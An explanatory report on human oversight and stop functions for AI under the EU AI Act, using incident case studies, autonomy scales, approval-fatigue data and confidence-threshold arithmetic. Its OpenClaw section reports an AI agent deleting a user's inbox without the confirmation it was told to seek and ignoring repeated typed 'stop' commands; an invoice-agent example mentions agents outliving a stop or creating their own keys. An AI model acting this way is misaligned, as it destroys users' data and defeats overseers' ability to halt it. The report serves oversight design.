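On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost control of an automated order router, a program that divides customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. The router did not use AI. The US markets regulator's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes the failure in detail.

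In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched this function on, so orders with that setting activated it again. The old function could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, the router generated more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, an average of roughly 1,500 a second.

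Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that would block further orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise automatic alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Earlier that morning an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned a router error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

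Knight had no procedure for halting the router if it malfunctioned and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse by activating the old function on those servers too. The earlier version was not a safe state, even though reverting is a natural first response to a bad update.

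By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more of 80 stocks than it had sold, and was short about $3.15 billion of 74 others, having sold shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013).

Cancelling unexecuted orders, which is all the EU's kill function strictly requires, would have done little here alone, because the market was executing orders almost as fast as they arrived and the router would have sent more. Knight needed to disconnect the router before looking for the cause. An automatic limit on repeated executions might have cut the router off much sooner, without anyone having to understand what was wrong. The case is good evidence of the damage a firm can suffer without a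 stopping procedure, but it does not show how well such procedures work in firms that have them.

### A robotaxi that stopped and then moved

On 2 October 2023 a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

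The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet, but her body was obstructing a wheel, and the wheel's spinning triggered a different safety response that stopped the car.

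Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. Connecting in a few seconds might be adequate if the car waits, but nobody can intervene within a twentieth of a second.

The technical investigators found no hardware or software fault that had caused the crash. The car stopped, then performed a manoeuvre designed as a safety measure. Its designers had treated the side of the road as the safe state, but its safety depended on where the pedestrian was. The software was no longer tracking her, although a camera showed her legs throughout. If uncertain states count as unsafe, as they do in ISO/IEC's definition, the car should have stayed where it was.

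Koopman recommends that after a collision a driverless car wait briefly for remote assistance, and not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone under the car. A stationary car can block traffic or an ambulance. Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for stranded taxis, and Koopman suggests this may have influenced the design. But a driver who has just hit something would get out and look before moving, and a driverless car needs a person to make an equivalent check.

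Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise initially told some regulators only that its car had stopped after hitting a woman, and did not mention that the car had then dragged her. A log that ends when a system first halts would also miss what happens next. The log should continue until staff have confirmed that the system is in its safe state.

### An e-mail agent and a typed request

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described losing control of OpenClaw, an AI agent that had access to her e-mail. She had told it to ask for confirmation before acting, but it began deleting her inbox without doing so. According to the post quoted by PC Gamer, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the small computer that hosted it.

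The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop, without success, and finally ended the program on the machine itself. The database describes an attempt to delete e-mails, while Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. Both descriptions come from Yue's own account.

The original instruction was lost during "context compaction", when the software shortens a long history so the model can keep working with it. An instruction to confirm first is only text in that history, so a summary can leave it out. According to Goldman, Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble and called the episode a "rookie mistake". A test too short to trigger compaction could not have revealed this fault.

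A typed "stop" is not a stop function, because it reaches the agent through the same software that is carrying out the deletions and works only if that software reads it in time and the model responds correctly. Ending the program on its host computer was a stop function, because it did not depend on the model, but it could be done only from that computer. Yue could have stopped the deletions from anywhere if she had been able to use her phone to revoke the agent's access at the e-mail provider.

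Sorting personal e-mail is not a high-risk use, so Article 14 would not have applied. The design fault still matters, because a provider could build a recruitment or benefits agent the same way and describe its chat window as a means of interrupting it.

### Credit scores, insulin and company accounts

The right stop depends on what a system does, as three hypothetical examples make clear.

In a credit-scoring system, the bank's loan software can have a switch that stops it from accepting new scores, so that the stop does not depend on the scoring model. Either the credit risk team or the duty manager can use it. When they do, some applications will have a score but no decision, and some rejection letters will be waiting to go out. In the safe state, the software holds the letters and marks these cases for human review. If it treated a missing score as a low one, it would keep rejecting applicants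 after the stop.

In the ISO/IEC specification's credit example, a wrong risk prediction blocks a loan. This is a failure, but the specification does not class it as an unsafe state. That seems too lenient for Article 14, which also protects fundamental rights, because a model that wrongly refuses one group of applicants causes the kind of harm that oversight is meant to prevent.

The bank then needs people to take over. If 400 applications arrive each day and its staff can assess 150, the backlog reaches 1,250 after five days. The bank might bring in extra staff or go back to a simpler scorecard, as long as it has checked beforehand that the scorecard still works. It should also reassess the decisions made since the fault began, which it can do only if it has logged which version of the model produced each score. The head of credit risk can allow a restart once the corrected model has passed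 a test on the affected cases.

In AESIA's example of an insulin-dosing system, the system proposes a dose, and the patient administers it only after a doctor has approved or adjusted it. The system can be deactivated immediately without difficulty, as AESIA demands, because the doctor can set the dose without it.

A pump that adjusts and delivers insulin by itself is a much harder case, because people with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin and can be in danger within hours if the pump switches off. A better design stops the AI's adjustments and keeps the pump running at a fixed rate that a doctor has set in advance. Under the machinery categories, this is a category 0 stop for the AI only, since the pump keeps its power.

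Even the fixed rate is not always safe. If the patient's blood sugar is already low, more insulin could be dangerous, so the pump should pause delivery and sound an alarm. If the sensor is at fault, the pump cannot reliably determine which response is right, so the patient has to measure their blood sugar separately. The safe state depends on the patient's condition when the stop occurs, so doctors would need to help write the rules.

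If the patient stops a dose partway, the pump must also show how much it has already delivered and include that amount in any later calculation. If the display shows only "dose cancelled" after 4 of 6 units, the patient may take the full 6 units by hand and end up with 10. Before the patient deliberately restarts the automatic mode, someone should check the sensor against a blood measurement.

**An AI agent with access to company accounts.** Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices through the company's bank, e-mail and bookkeeping systems. This use alone is probably not high-risk, although an agent that also screened job applicants would be. (Requiring a person to approve each payment is a separate safeguard, which belongs with the choice of autonomy level.)

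Ending the program may not be enough, because the agent could have started other programs or scheduled tasks that are still running. The company should also withdraw the agent's access at the bank and the other services. Some access keys remain valid until they expire, so an agent with a one-hour key could keep making payments for most of an hour after someone has pressed stop. The finance team should be able to do all this from a phone with one command. The agent should not be permitted to create new keys for itself.

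If the stop comes midway through a batch of 80 payments, 30 may have reached the suppliers, 20 may be on their way, and 30 may still be in the queue. The company can delete the queued payments and ask the bank to hold back those on their way, but it has to ask suppliers to return any wrong payments they have received. A clerk then makes any urgent payments by hand.

The greatest risk may come with the restart. If the agent restarts the batch from the beginning, it will pay the first 30 suppliers twice. Each payment needs a unique reference that the bank or the bookkeeping system checks, so that a second attempt has no effect. Someone in finance, not just the developer who fixed the fault, should decide when the agent can start again, and could set a low spending limit at first.

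### When the deployer must suspend use

Article 14 does not specify when to use a stop function, but Article 26(5) requires deployers to stop using a system when they have reason to consider that using it according to its instructions may result in a risk as defined in Article 79(1). That definition, borrowed from the EU's general rules on product safety checks, covers risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose.

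The deployer must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, "without undue delay", and must suspend use. "Without undue delay" applies to informing, and the text sets no separate deadline for suspension, but it would be odd to report a dangerous system promptly and keep it running in the meantime.

The duty to suspend use applies once there is "reason to consider" that a risk may result, even without proof of harm. For example, if a benefits agency finds that its eligibility system wrongly rejects many more applicants with disabilities than others, it cannot wait for the provider to confirm the cause. If the agency caused the problem by ignoring the instructions for use, the duty to suspend does not literally apply, because the text refers only to use in accordance with them. The agency would instead be breaching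 its separate duty to follow the instructions, and would have to correct how it uses the system.

Deployers must report serious incidents faster. Under the Act, these include deaths and breaches of fundamental rights obligations. The deployer must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules for providers in Article 73 apply to the deployer with the necessary changes. Police and other law enforcement authorities do not have to hand over sensitive operational data.

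Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. This concession refers only to monitoring, so a bank would take a risk by assuming that it was also exempt from having to suspend a faulty credit-scoring system.

Suspension may last for weeks, so it depends even more than an emergency stop on having another way to do the work. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers and kept no manual procedure can still switch its system off, but families would then receive no decisions. The agency would also have a strong motive not to find a "reason to consider" that anything was wrong. Article 26(5) does not require a fallback, but a deployer that wants to be able to comply should prepare one before it starts using the system.

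## Autonomy levels and what they do to the human's ability to intervene

A stop function or an override helps only if the overseer notices a fault in time to use it, which depends on how much the system does before anyone checks its work. Article 14(3) refers to the "level of autonomy" but gives no scale for it. Engineers and researchers have produced several scales, which measure different things.

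### The scales in use

The best-known scale comes from research on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators could work such vehicles and their mechanical arms with varying amounts of help from a computer. Later authors usually condense their three-page table of levels into ten lines:

| Level | What the computer does |
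|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
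| 10 | Decides and acts without involving anyone |

This scale measures who decides and what the operator is told. For oversight, the biggest step is from level 5 to level 6. If the operator does not respond, the computer takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the operator can only try to reverse what the computer has already done.

A single autonomy level is too coarse for a system that automates one part of a task and leaves another to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A benefits system might automatically fetch an applicant's tax records and calculate the household income, then leave the award and the payment to a caseworker.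 The caseworker has full control of the decision but may see only an income figure, so a mistake in the records can go unnoticed.

SAE International, an engineering association, classifies driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The levels depend on who has to drive and who has to respond when the automation reaches its limits, not on how well the car drives. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road the whole time. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver can look away but must take over on request. At level 4, the car doesn't need the driver as a fallback within those conditions.

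ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, defines seven grades of automation. The middle grade, "conditional automation", covers systems that perform a specific task for a sustained period while a person stands ready to take over. The top grade, "autonomy", covers only systems that can change their own goals or intended domain of use without outside control. Under that definition, a benefits system that pays thousands of awards without human review is automated but not autonomous. The AI Act uses the word more loosely, since it defines AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy". A provider could therefore truthfully report that its product is not autonomous in the ISO/IEC sense, even if the product needs a great deal of oversight under Article 14.

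The newest of these scales is for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement, and names each level after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
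| 1 | Operator | Direct all the work; the agent acts only on request or after approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plan and work alongside the agent, edit its work, take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Give feedback and pause the agent, perhaps without being able to edit its output or take over |
| 4 | Approver | Supply passwords, resolve blockages and sign off consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

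Feng and colleagues describe how one agent, with the same model and tools, would handle a request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI at each of the five autonomy levels. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A provider that finds its system too autonomous to oversee can redesign it to consult people more often without making the model less capable.

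Two of these levels are hard to reconcile with Article 14(4), which requires that the overseer be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. At level 3 the overseer may be unable to change the output directly, and can only refuse to use it or message the agent. At level 5 the off-switch stops everything, so the overseer cannot correct one action and let the others continue. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the five levels but describes a level 5 user who can only monitor. A high-risk system built that way, with no off-switch, would not comply with Article 14.

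An autonomy level means little without the name of its scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one by Morris and colleagues in which "AI as a consultant" is level 2 and the AI acts only when a person calls on it. At level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. "Approval" is also ambiguous. A level 1 user approves every action the agent proposes, while a level 4 user approves only consequential ones, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge may be hard for an agent to identify.

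### In the loop, on the loop, in command

EU policy documents use simpler terms from ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group published in 2019. Besides human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop, the guidelines include a third model, human-in-command. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the legal newsletter In Principle, explains that a human in command supervises the system as a whole and decides when and how to use it. If an AI system set employees' pay rises, a manager who was only in command would check that the results stayed within an agreed level of parity, but would not look at any individual's rise.

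An organisation can combine them. A benefits agency can have officials who approve each award and a director who can withdraw the system altogether.

Apart from the two-person check on biometric matches, the Act does not seem to impose any of these models. AESIA, the Spanish agency, goes much further in its guide, treating human command as necessary for every system. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. It advises against a human on the loop for these uses because the effects on people's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. Whichever arrangement the deployer chooses, AESIA wants immediate deactivation to be possible and a record to be kept of both what the system proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did.

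AESIA defines human-on-the-loop more narrowly than usual. Its definition covers only supervision after the fact, in which the system completes an action by itself and a person may reverse it later. The usual definition also covers an overseer who can step in while the system is running. An official who can block a payment during a two-day holding period is on the loop in the usual sense, but has no clear place in AESIA's scheme. AESIA's advice therefore makes most sense as a warning against relying on later correction, and it does not rule out live supervision with a veto.

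The guide is somewhat inconsistent. It recommends that a person approve each action in high-risk uses, but accepts that the volume often makes this impossible. Its introduction also says that human involvement in every decision is often undesirable. It offers no rule for a high-risk system that handles more cases than people can read.

AESIA also leaves the choice of level to the deployer, although Article 14(3) requires the provider to identify the oversight measures. The two are compatible if the provider builds several settings and states in the instructions which uses each setting suits. A deployer that chose a more autonomous setting than the instructions allow would breach its duty to follow them.

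### A benefits system at three levels

One of AESIA's two running examples is a system that awards aid to families. The system proposes an amount, and a public official checks it against the family's economic and social circumstances before setting the final figure. AESIA wants a human in the loop here because the decision is not urgent and greatly affects the family.

The same software could run with more autonomy. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agency receives 500 applications a week and considers three arrangements:

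| | Approval | Veto period | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | An official approves each award, and the system cannot pay without this | The system decides, and the decision takes effect after two working days unless an official blocks it | The system decides and pays at once |
| What the overseer sees | The application, the documents and the proposed amount | A queue of decisions with short reasons; the official opens some files | A sample of 100 of the month's 2,000 cases, plus totals and complaints |
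| What can still be reversed | Everything, because nothing has happened yet | Everything for two days, then only the amount | The amount, but not what the family did without |
| Sheridan and Verplank's level | 5 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| AESIA's term | In the loop | None that clearly fits | On the loop |

Suppose the system mistakes one month of overtime for regular pay and awards a family €300 a month instead of €700. Under the approval arrangement, an official who checks the payslips can correct the figure before the family hears anything, but one in a hurry may miss the mistake and approve the wrong award.

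An agency choosing between a veto period and an approval requirement is partly choosing between error and delay. With a veto period, a wrong award goes out unless an official stops it, so an official who is sick or has too many cases to review lets it through just as if they had agreed. If an official must approve each award first, applications pile up when officials are away, and families wait for money they need.

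Under later review, this family's case has a 95% chance of being left out of the first month's sample. If a reviewer finds the mistake, the agency can pay the missing €400, but it cannot undo the loan the family took out to cover the rent. Correcting an overpayment can also do harm. A family that received €700 a month instead of €300 for six months would owe the agency €2,400, and would probably have spent it.

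### How automation can weaken the overseer

The table compares the three arrangements as if the official were equally able in each. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend judging any division of work by its effects on people, including mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. More automation usually reduces mental workload. But an official who no longer works through files loses touch with what a normal case looks like, and checks less because the system is nearly always right. After two years the official may no longer be able to calculate an award by hand. The official also becomes worse at judging when to use the override button, even though the button still works.

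Human factors researchers call operators "out of the loop" when automation has left them less able to notice a failure and take over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a possible remedy, since the person and the machine share the task and the operator stays involved.

Car designers face the same choice. In traded control, the car and the driver take turns being in charge. In shared control, both act on the steering at once. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate which of the two copes better with the known pitfalls of automation. Traded control lets the driver rest, but safety then depends on the handover, when a driver who was reading has to understand the traffic before doing anything useful. A time budget therefore has to allow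 longer for both noticing a problem and diagnosing it.

None of this gives providers a formula. The researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ frustratingly from real operations. They want research to focus less on constrained, artificial situations and more on the problems of real workplaces.

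### What users do when an agent asks for permission

Evidence from real work with AI agents is now available on a very large scale, but most of it concerns software development, and much of it comes from the AI company Anthropic, which sells the product it is studying.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, which put a human in the loop in the strict sense. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). The company described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the approval rate at 97%.

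A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 of them. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they knew to be a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. (Nothing dangerous ran when the others approved.)

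Repetition made testers less likely to block dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An official who approves a hundred awards a day is in a similar position, although an award probably gets more thought than a line of code.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the 13.6% may understate how careful developers are with their own files. But many real users had arranged not to receive the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. As of June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

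The number of steps explains part of this. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied a sample of GitHub Copilot's coding-agent traffic from June 2026, which contained 13 million sessions and 761 million calls to a language model, or about 59 calls per session. Nearly every call was accompanied by a tool use. Users gave instructions only occasionally, and each instruction set off a long series of steps. A user who wanted to approve every tool use would face dozens of requests in an average session.

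How often people intervene also depends on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, against 3% of individual permission requests. A plan lets the user judge the approach, such as how to fix a fault, before the work starts. For a benefits agency, this suggests asking senior officials to approve how the system treats overtime, as well as caseworkers to approve each resulting award.

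### Approving less and intervening better

There is a respectable argument that experienced users are right to give up approving everything. It rests mainly on Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, before the company changed the default. New users let Claude Code run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the point at which the agent stops.)

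In Anthropic's interpretation, users change how they oversee the AI as they gain experience. Beginners check each step beforehand and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that rules requiring human approval of every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. This position is close to the wording of Article 14 but further from AESIA's recommendation.

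The data are better evidence that users' habits changed than that oversight improved. Anthropic did not measure whether users interrupted at the right moments. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Other reasons had little to do with catching errors. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

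The study also found less human involvement in complex tasks, which are harder to supervise. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the records sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Software is also an unusually favourable case, as Anthropic acknowledges. A developer can run the program and see whether it works before releasing it. A benefits official cannot test an award this way and has to repeat much of the original assessment to check it.

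Suppose that 20 of the agency's 500 weekly applications have a wrong proposed award, and that its officials have 50 hours a week for checking. If they approve every case, they have six minutes for each and might spot 30% of the errors, or 6 of the 20. If they check only 100 cases, they have half an hour for each and might spot 80% of the errors in those cases.

- If they pick the 100 cases at random, these will contain about 4 errors, and the officials will catch about 3.
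- If they can pick cases so well that the 100 contain 12 of the errors, they will catch about 10.

Reviewing a selected fifth of the cases does better than approving everything only if that fifth contains at least 8 of the 20 errors. An experienced developer watching an agent may well be that good at spotting likely errors. An agency would have to show that its officials, or whatever tool picks the cases for them, are too. No person reviews the decisions for the other 400 families.

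Anthropic's own answer is "auto mode", in which a separate automated check, called a classifier, blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own environment. In the comparison with the 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model did the grading and the two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

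Article 14 does not let a provider replace the overseer with a better-performing classifier. In Principle argues that machines may help people oversee an AI system, for example by supplying information, but cannot replace a person who understands what the system is doing. On that view, the classifier is a useful safeguard but does not count as human oversight, so the provider still needs a person who can override the system. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

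### When the level on paper is not the real one

A system's documentation may place it at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with an official who approves each award. But if the official signs everything without reading it, the system in practice operates at level 7, acting first and informing someone afterwards.

The gap can appear even when people take their work seriously. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour on four analytical decisions and on the final recommendation. On the analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the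 50% expected by chance.

Since both options were defensible, the trial measures whether the specialists or the agent decided, not how well experts catch errors. Formally, the specialists made every choice, and more than half of them felt that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. But 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. If an inspector had asked these specialists whether they had exercised independent judgement, they would have sincerely said yes, and that answer would have been misleading.

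The actual level of autonomy can also change without any decision by the deployer. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans ran in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. Anthropic gave notice, and at first made auto mode opt-in for customers on its enterprise plan. Coding is not a high-risk use, but a provider could change the defaults of a recruitment or benefits agent in the same way. A deployer that relies on human approval of each output should set that requirement itself and check it after every update.

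Researchers have proposed ways to establish an agent's level independently of what its developer claims. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes how to score the code that runs an agent, based on the agent's possible impact and the oversight built into it, without running the agent. Feng and colleagues consider this a reasonable first step, but object that code does not capture how users and agents interact. They would have the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then with increasing human help until it reached a pass mark. An outside body could then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after a significant change. Either method could expose a design that differs from its description, but not an official who has stopped reading, because that depends on the deployer's workplace.

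EU data protection law was dealing with nominal human involvement before the AI Act existed. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The word "solely" gives organisations an incentive to add a person at the end of the process and describe the decision as human.

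The EU's Court of Justice limited that possibility in December 2023, in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who was refused a loan after a poor score wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient.

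The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation, the credit agency would fall outside Article 22, while the lender, which made the formal decision, would generally lack the information about how the score was produced. The Court therefore focused on what determines the result rather than on who signs the decision.

For the benefits agency, this means an official's signature may not be enough to take an award outside Article 22. The judgment concerned two separate organisations, so applying it to a system and an official within one agency is an extension, though a natural one. The Court also set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and officials may agree with the system 97% of the time simply because it is usually right. The agency would have a stronger case if it could show that its officials have information beyond the proposed amount,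 have time to read it, and sometimes reach a different result.

A real human decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the benefits system stays high-risk under the AI Act whether or not a human makes the decision. If an agency cannot give its officials enough time to carry out the approval step, it would do better to drop the step, admit that its awards are automated, and find a legal basis and a proper appeal procedure for them.

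## How a confidence threshold decides which cases go to a person

A confidence score is a number the system attaches to an output to indicate how likely the output is to be right. If the score is below a set threshold, the system passes the case to a person, which engineers call escalation. Article 14 does not mention confidence scores or thresholds, but providers use them because a person often cannot check every case, as with the benefits agency and its 500 applications a week.

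The procedure has three steps:

1. The system produces an output and a score *p* between 0 and 1.
2. If *p* is at or above a threshold *t*, the output stands.
3. If *p* is below *t*, the case goes to a reviewer, who makes the decision.

Outputs above the confidence threshold take effect without human review, so they are automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to them even if people decide all the other cases. Under Article 14(4) of the AI Act, the overseer must also be able to override these outputs, for example after a complaint, so a threshold can only be part of the oversight.

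### Setting the threshold from costs

The idea of a confidence threshold comes from early research on pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for deciding when a recognition system should decline to answer. In the rule's simplest form, declining carries a fixed penalty *c*, expressed as a fraction of the penalty for an error, and the system should answer only if it is at least 1 − *c* confident. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the system should answer whenever its confidence is above 80%, whether that is 88% or 96%.

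A fixed cost is too simple when the case goes to a person, who takes time and can also be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, allow for both by adding the expert's errors to the cost of asking. If *C* is the cost of an error, *R* the cost of a review and *e* the reviewer's error rate, the system should escalate when

(1 − *p*) × *C* > *R* + *e* × *C*

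The left side is the expected cost of letting the output stand, and the right side is the expected cost of a review. Dividing by *C* and rearranging gives the threshold:

escalate when *p* < 1 − *e* − *R*/*C*

Suppose an error costs €2,000, a review costs €20 and reviewers are wrong in 4% of cases. A review then has an expected cost of €100, made up of €20 for the reviewer's time and €80 for possible mistakes. An output with a score of 93% has an expected cost of €140 without review, so the system should escalate it. At 97%, the expected cost without review is €60, so the output should stand. The two options cost the same at 95%, which is the threshold.

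Raising the cost of an error from €2,000 to €20,000 raises the threshold only from 95% to 95.9%, because the reviewer's mistakes become more expensive too. The threshold can never exceed 96%, because above that score the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the system.

A low estimate of the cost of an error has a larger effect. At €200, the threshold falls to 86%. A benefits agency might estimate €200 if it counts only its own cost of correcting an award, and €2,000 if it also counts what a family loses when it cannot pay the rent. Oversight is meant to protect the family, so the agency should count the family's loss, even though any price for it will be debatable.

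The formula also assumes that all errors cost the same. If wrongly refusing an applicant costs €2,000 and wrongly paying one costs €200, the system needs two thresholds. If a review costs €20 and, for simplicity, the reviewer is never wrong, the system should refuse automatically only when its confidence that the applicant is ineligible is at least 99%. It can approve automatically when its confidence that the applicant is eligible is at least 90%. A person decides all other cases.

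No single organisation has all the numbers needed to set the threshold. The provider can test how reliable the confidence scores are, but only the deployer knows what its reviews cost and how often its reviewers are wrong. A provider that ships a fixed threshold, such as 95%, is guessing at those last two figures and should at least state its assumptions in the instructions for use.

### Why weaker reviewers should get fewer cases

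If the reviewers are wrong in 15% of cases instead of 4%, a review has an expected cost of €320 and the threshold falls to 84%. An output with a score of 90% should now be used without review, because sending it to these reviewers would replace a 10% chance of error with a 15% chance.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. The model would normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model's uncertain answer is better. Similarly, a system should escalate fewer cases from a group that the reviewer is biased against.

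The arithmetic is sound, but it is an awkward basis for human oversight because a deployer could justify less review by employing worse reviewers. Article 26(2) requires reviewers to be competent. Better reviewers are also usually worth the extra cost. If doubling the time per case raised the cost of a review to €40 but cut the error rate from 15% to 4%, the expected cost per review, including errors, would fall from €320 to €120.

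The error rate in the formula must come from the cases that reviewers receive, which are likely to be harder than average. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a system that looks for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Individual volunteers had correctly labelled about 96% of the photographs in a broad sample. The researchers then showed 198 paid participants only photographs that the system had deferred. Without information from the AI, the participants were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

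That comparison exaggerates the drop, because the two groups were different people and the researchers had chosen the deferred photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. But people and the model tended to get the same photographs wrong. Participants who did not see the model's prediction were right 66% of the time on photographs it had classified correctly and 51% of the time on those it had got wrong. If a deployer's reviewers were wrong on 42% of escalated cases, the threshold in the €2,000 example would fall from 95% to 57%.

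Reviewers can also behave differently when they learn that the AI has declined to answer. In the Serengeti experiment, participants' accuracy rose to 62% when they learned only that the system had deferred, perhaps because they looked more carefully. Showing them the model's uncertain prediction made them less accurate on average.

The message had a worse effect in a medical experiment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to decide how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, based on written cases. An AI model estimated the likelihood of three causes. For some clinicians, the display hid the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and showed a message that the model "defers to you".

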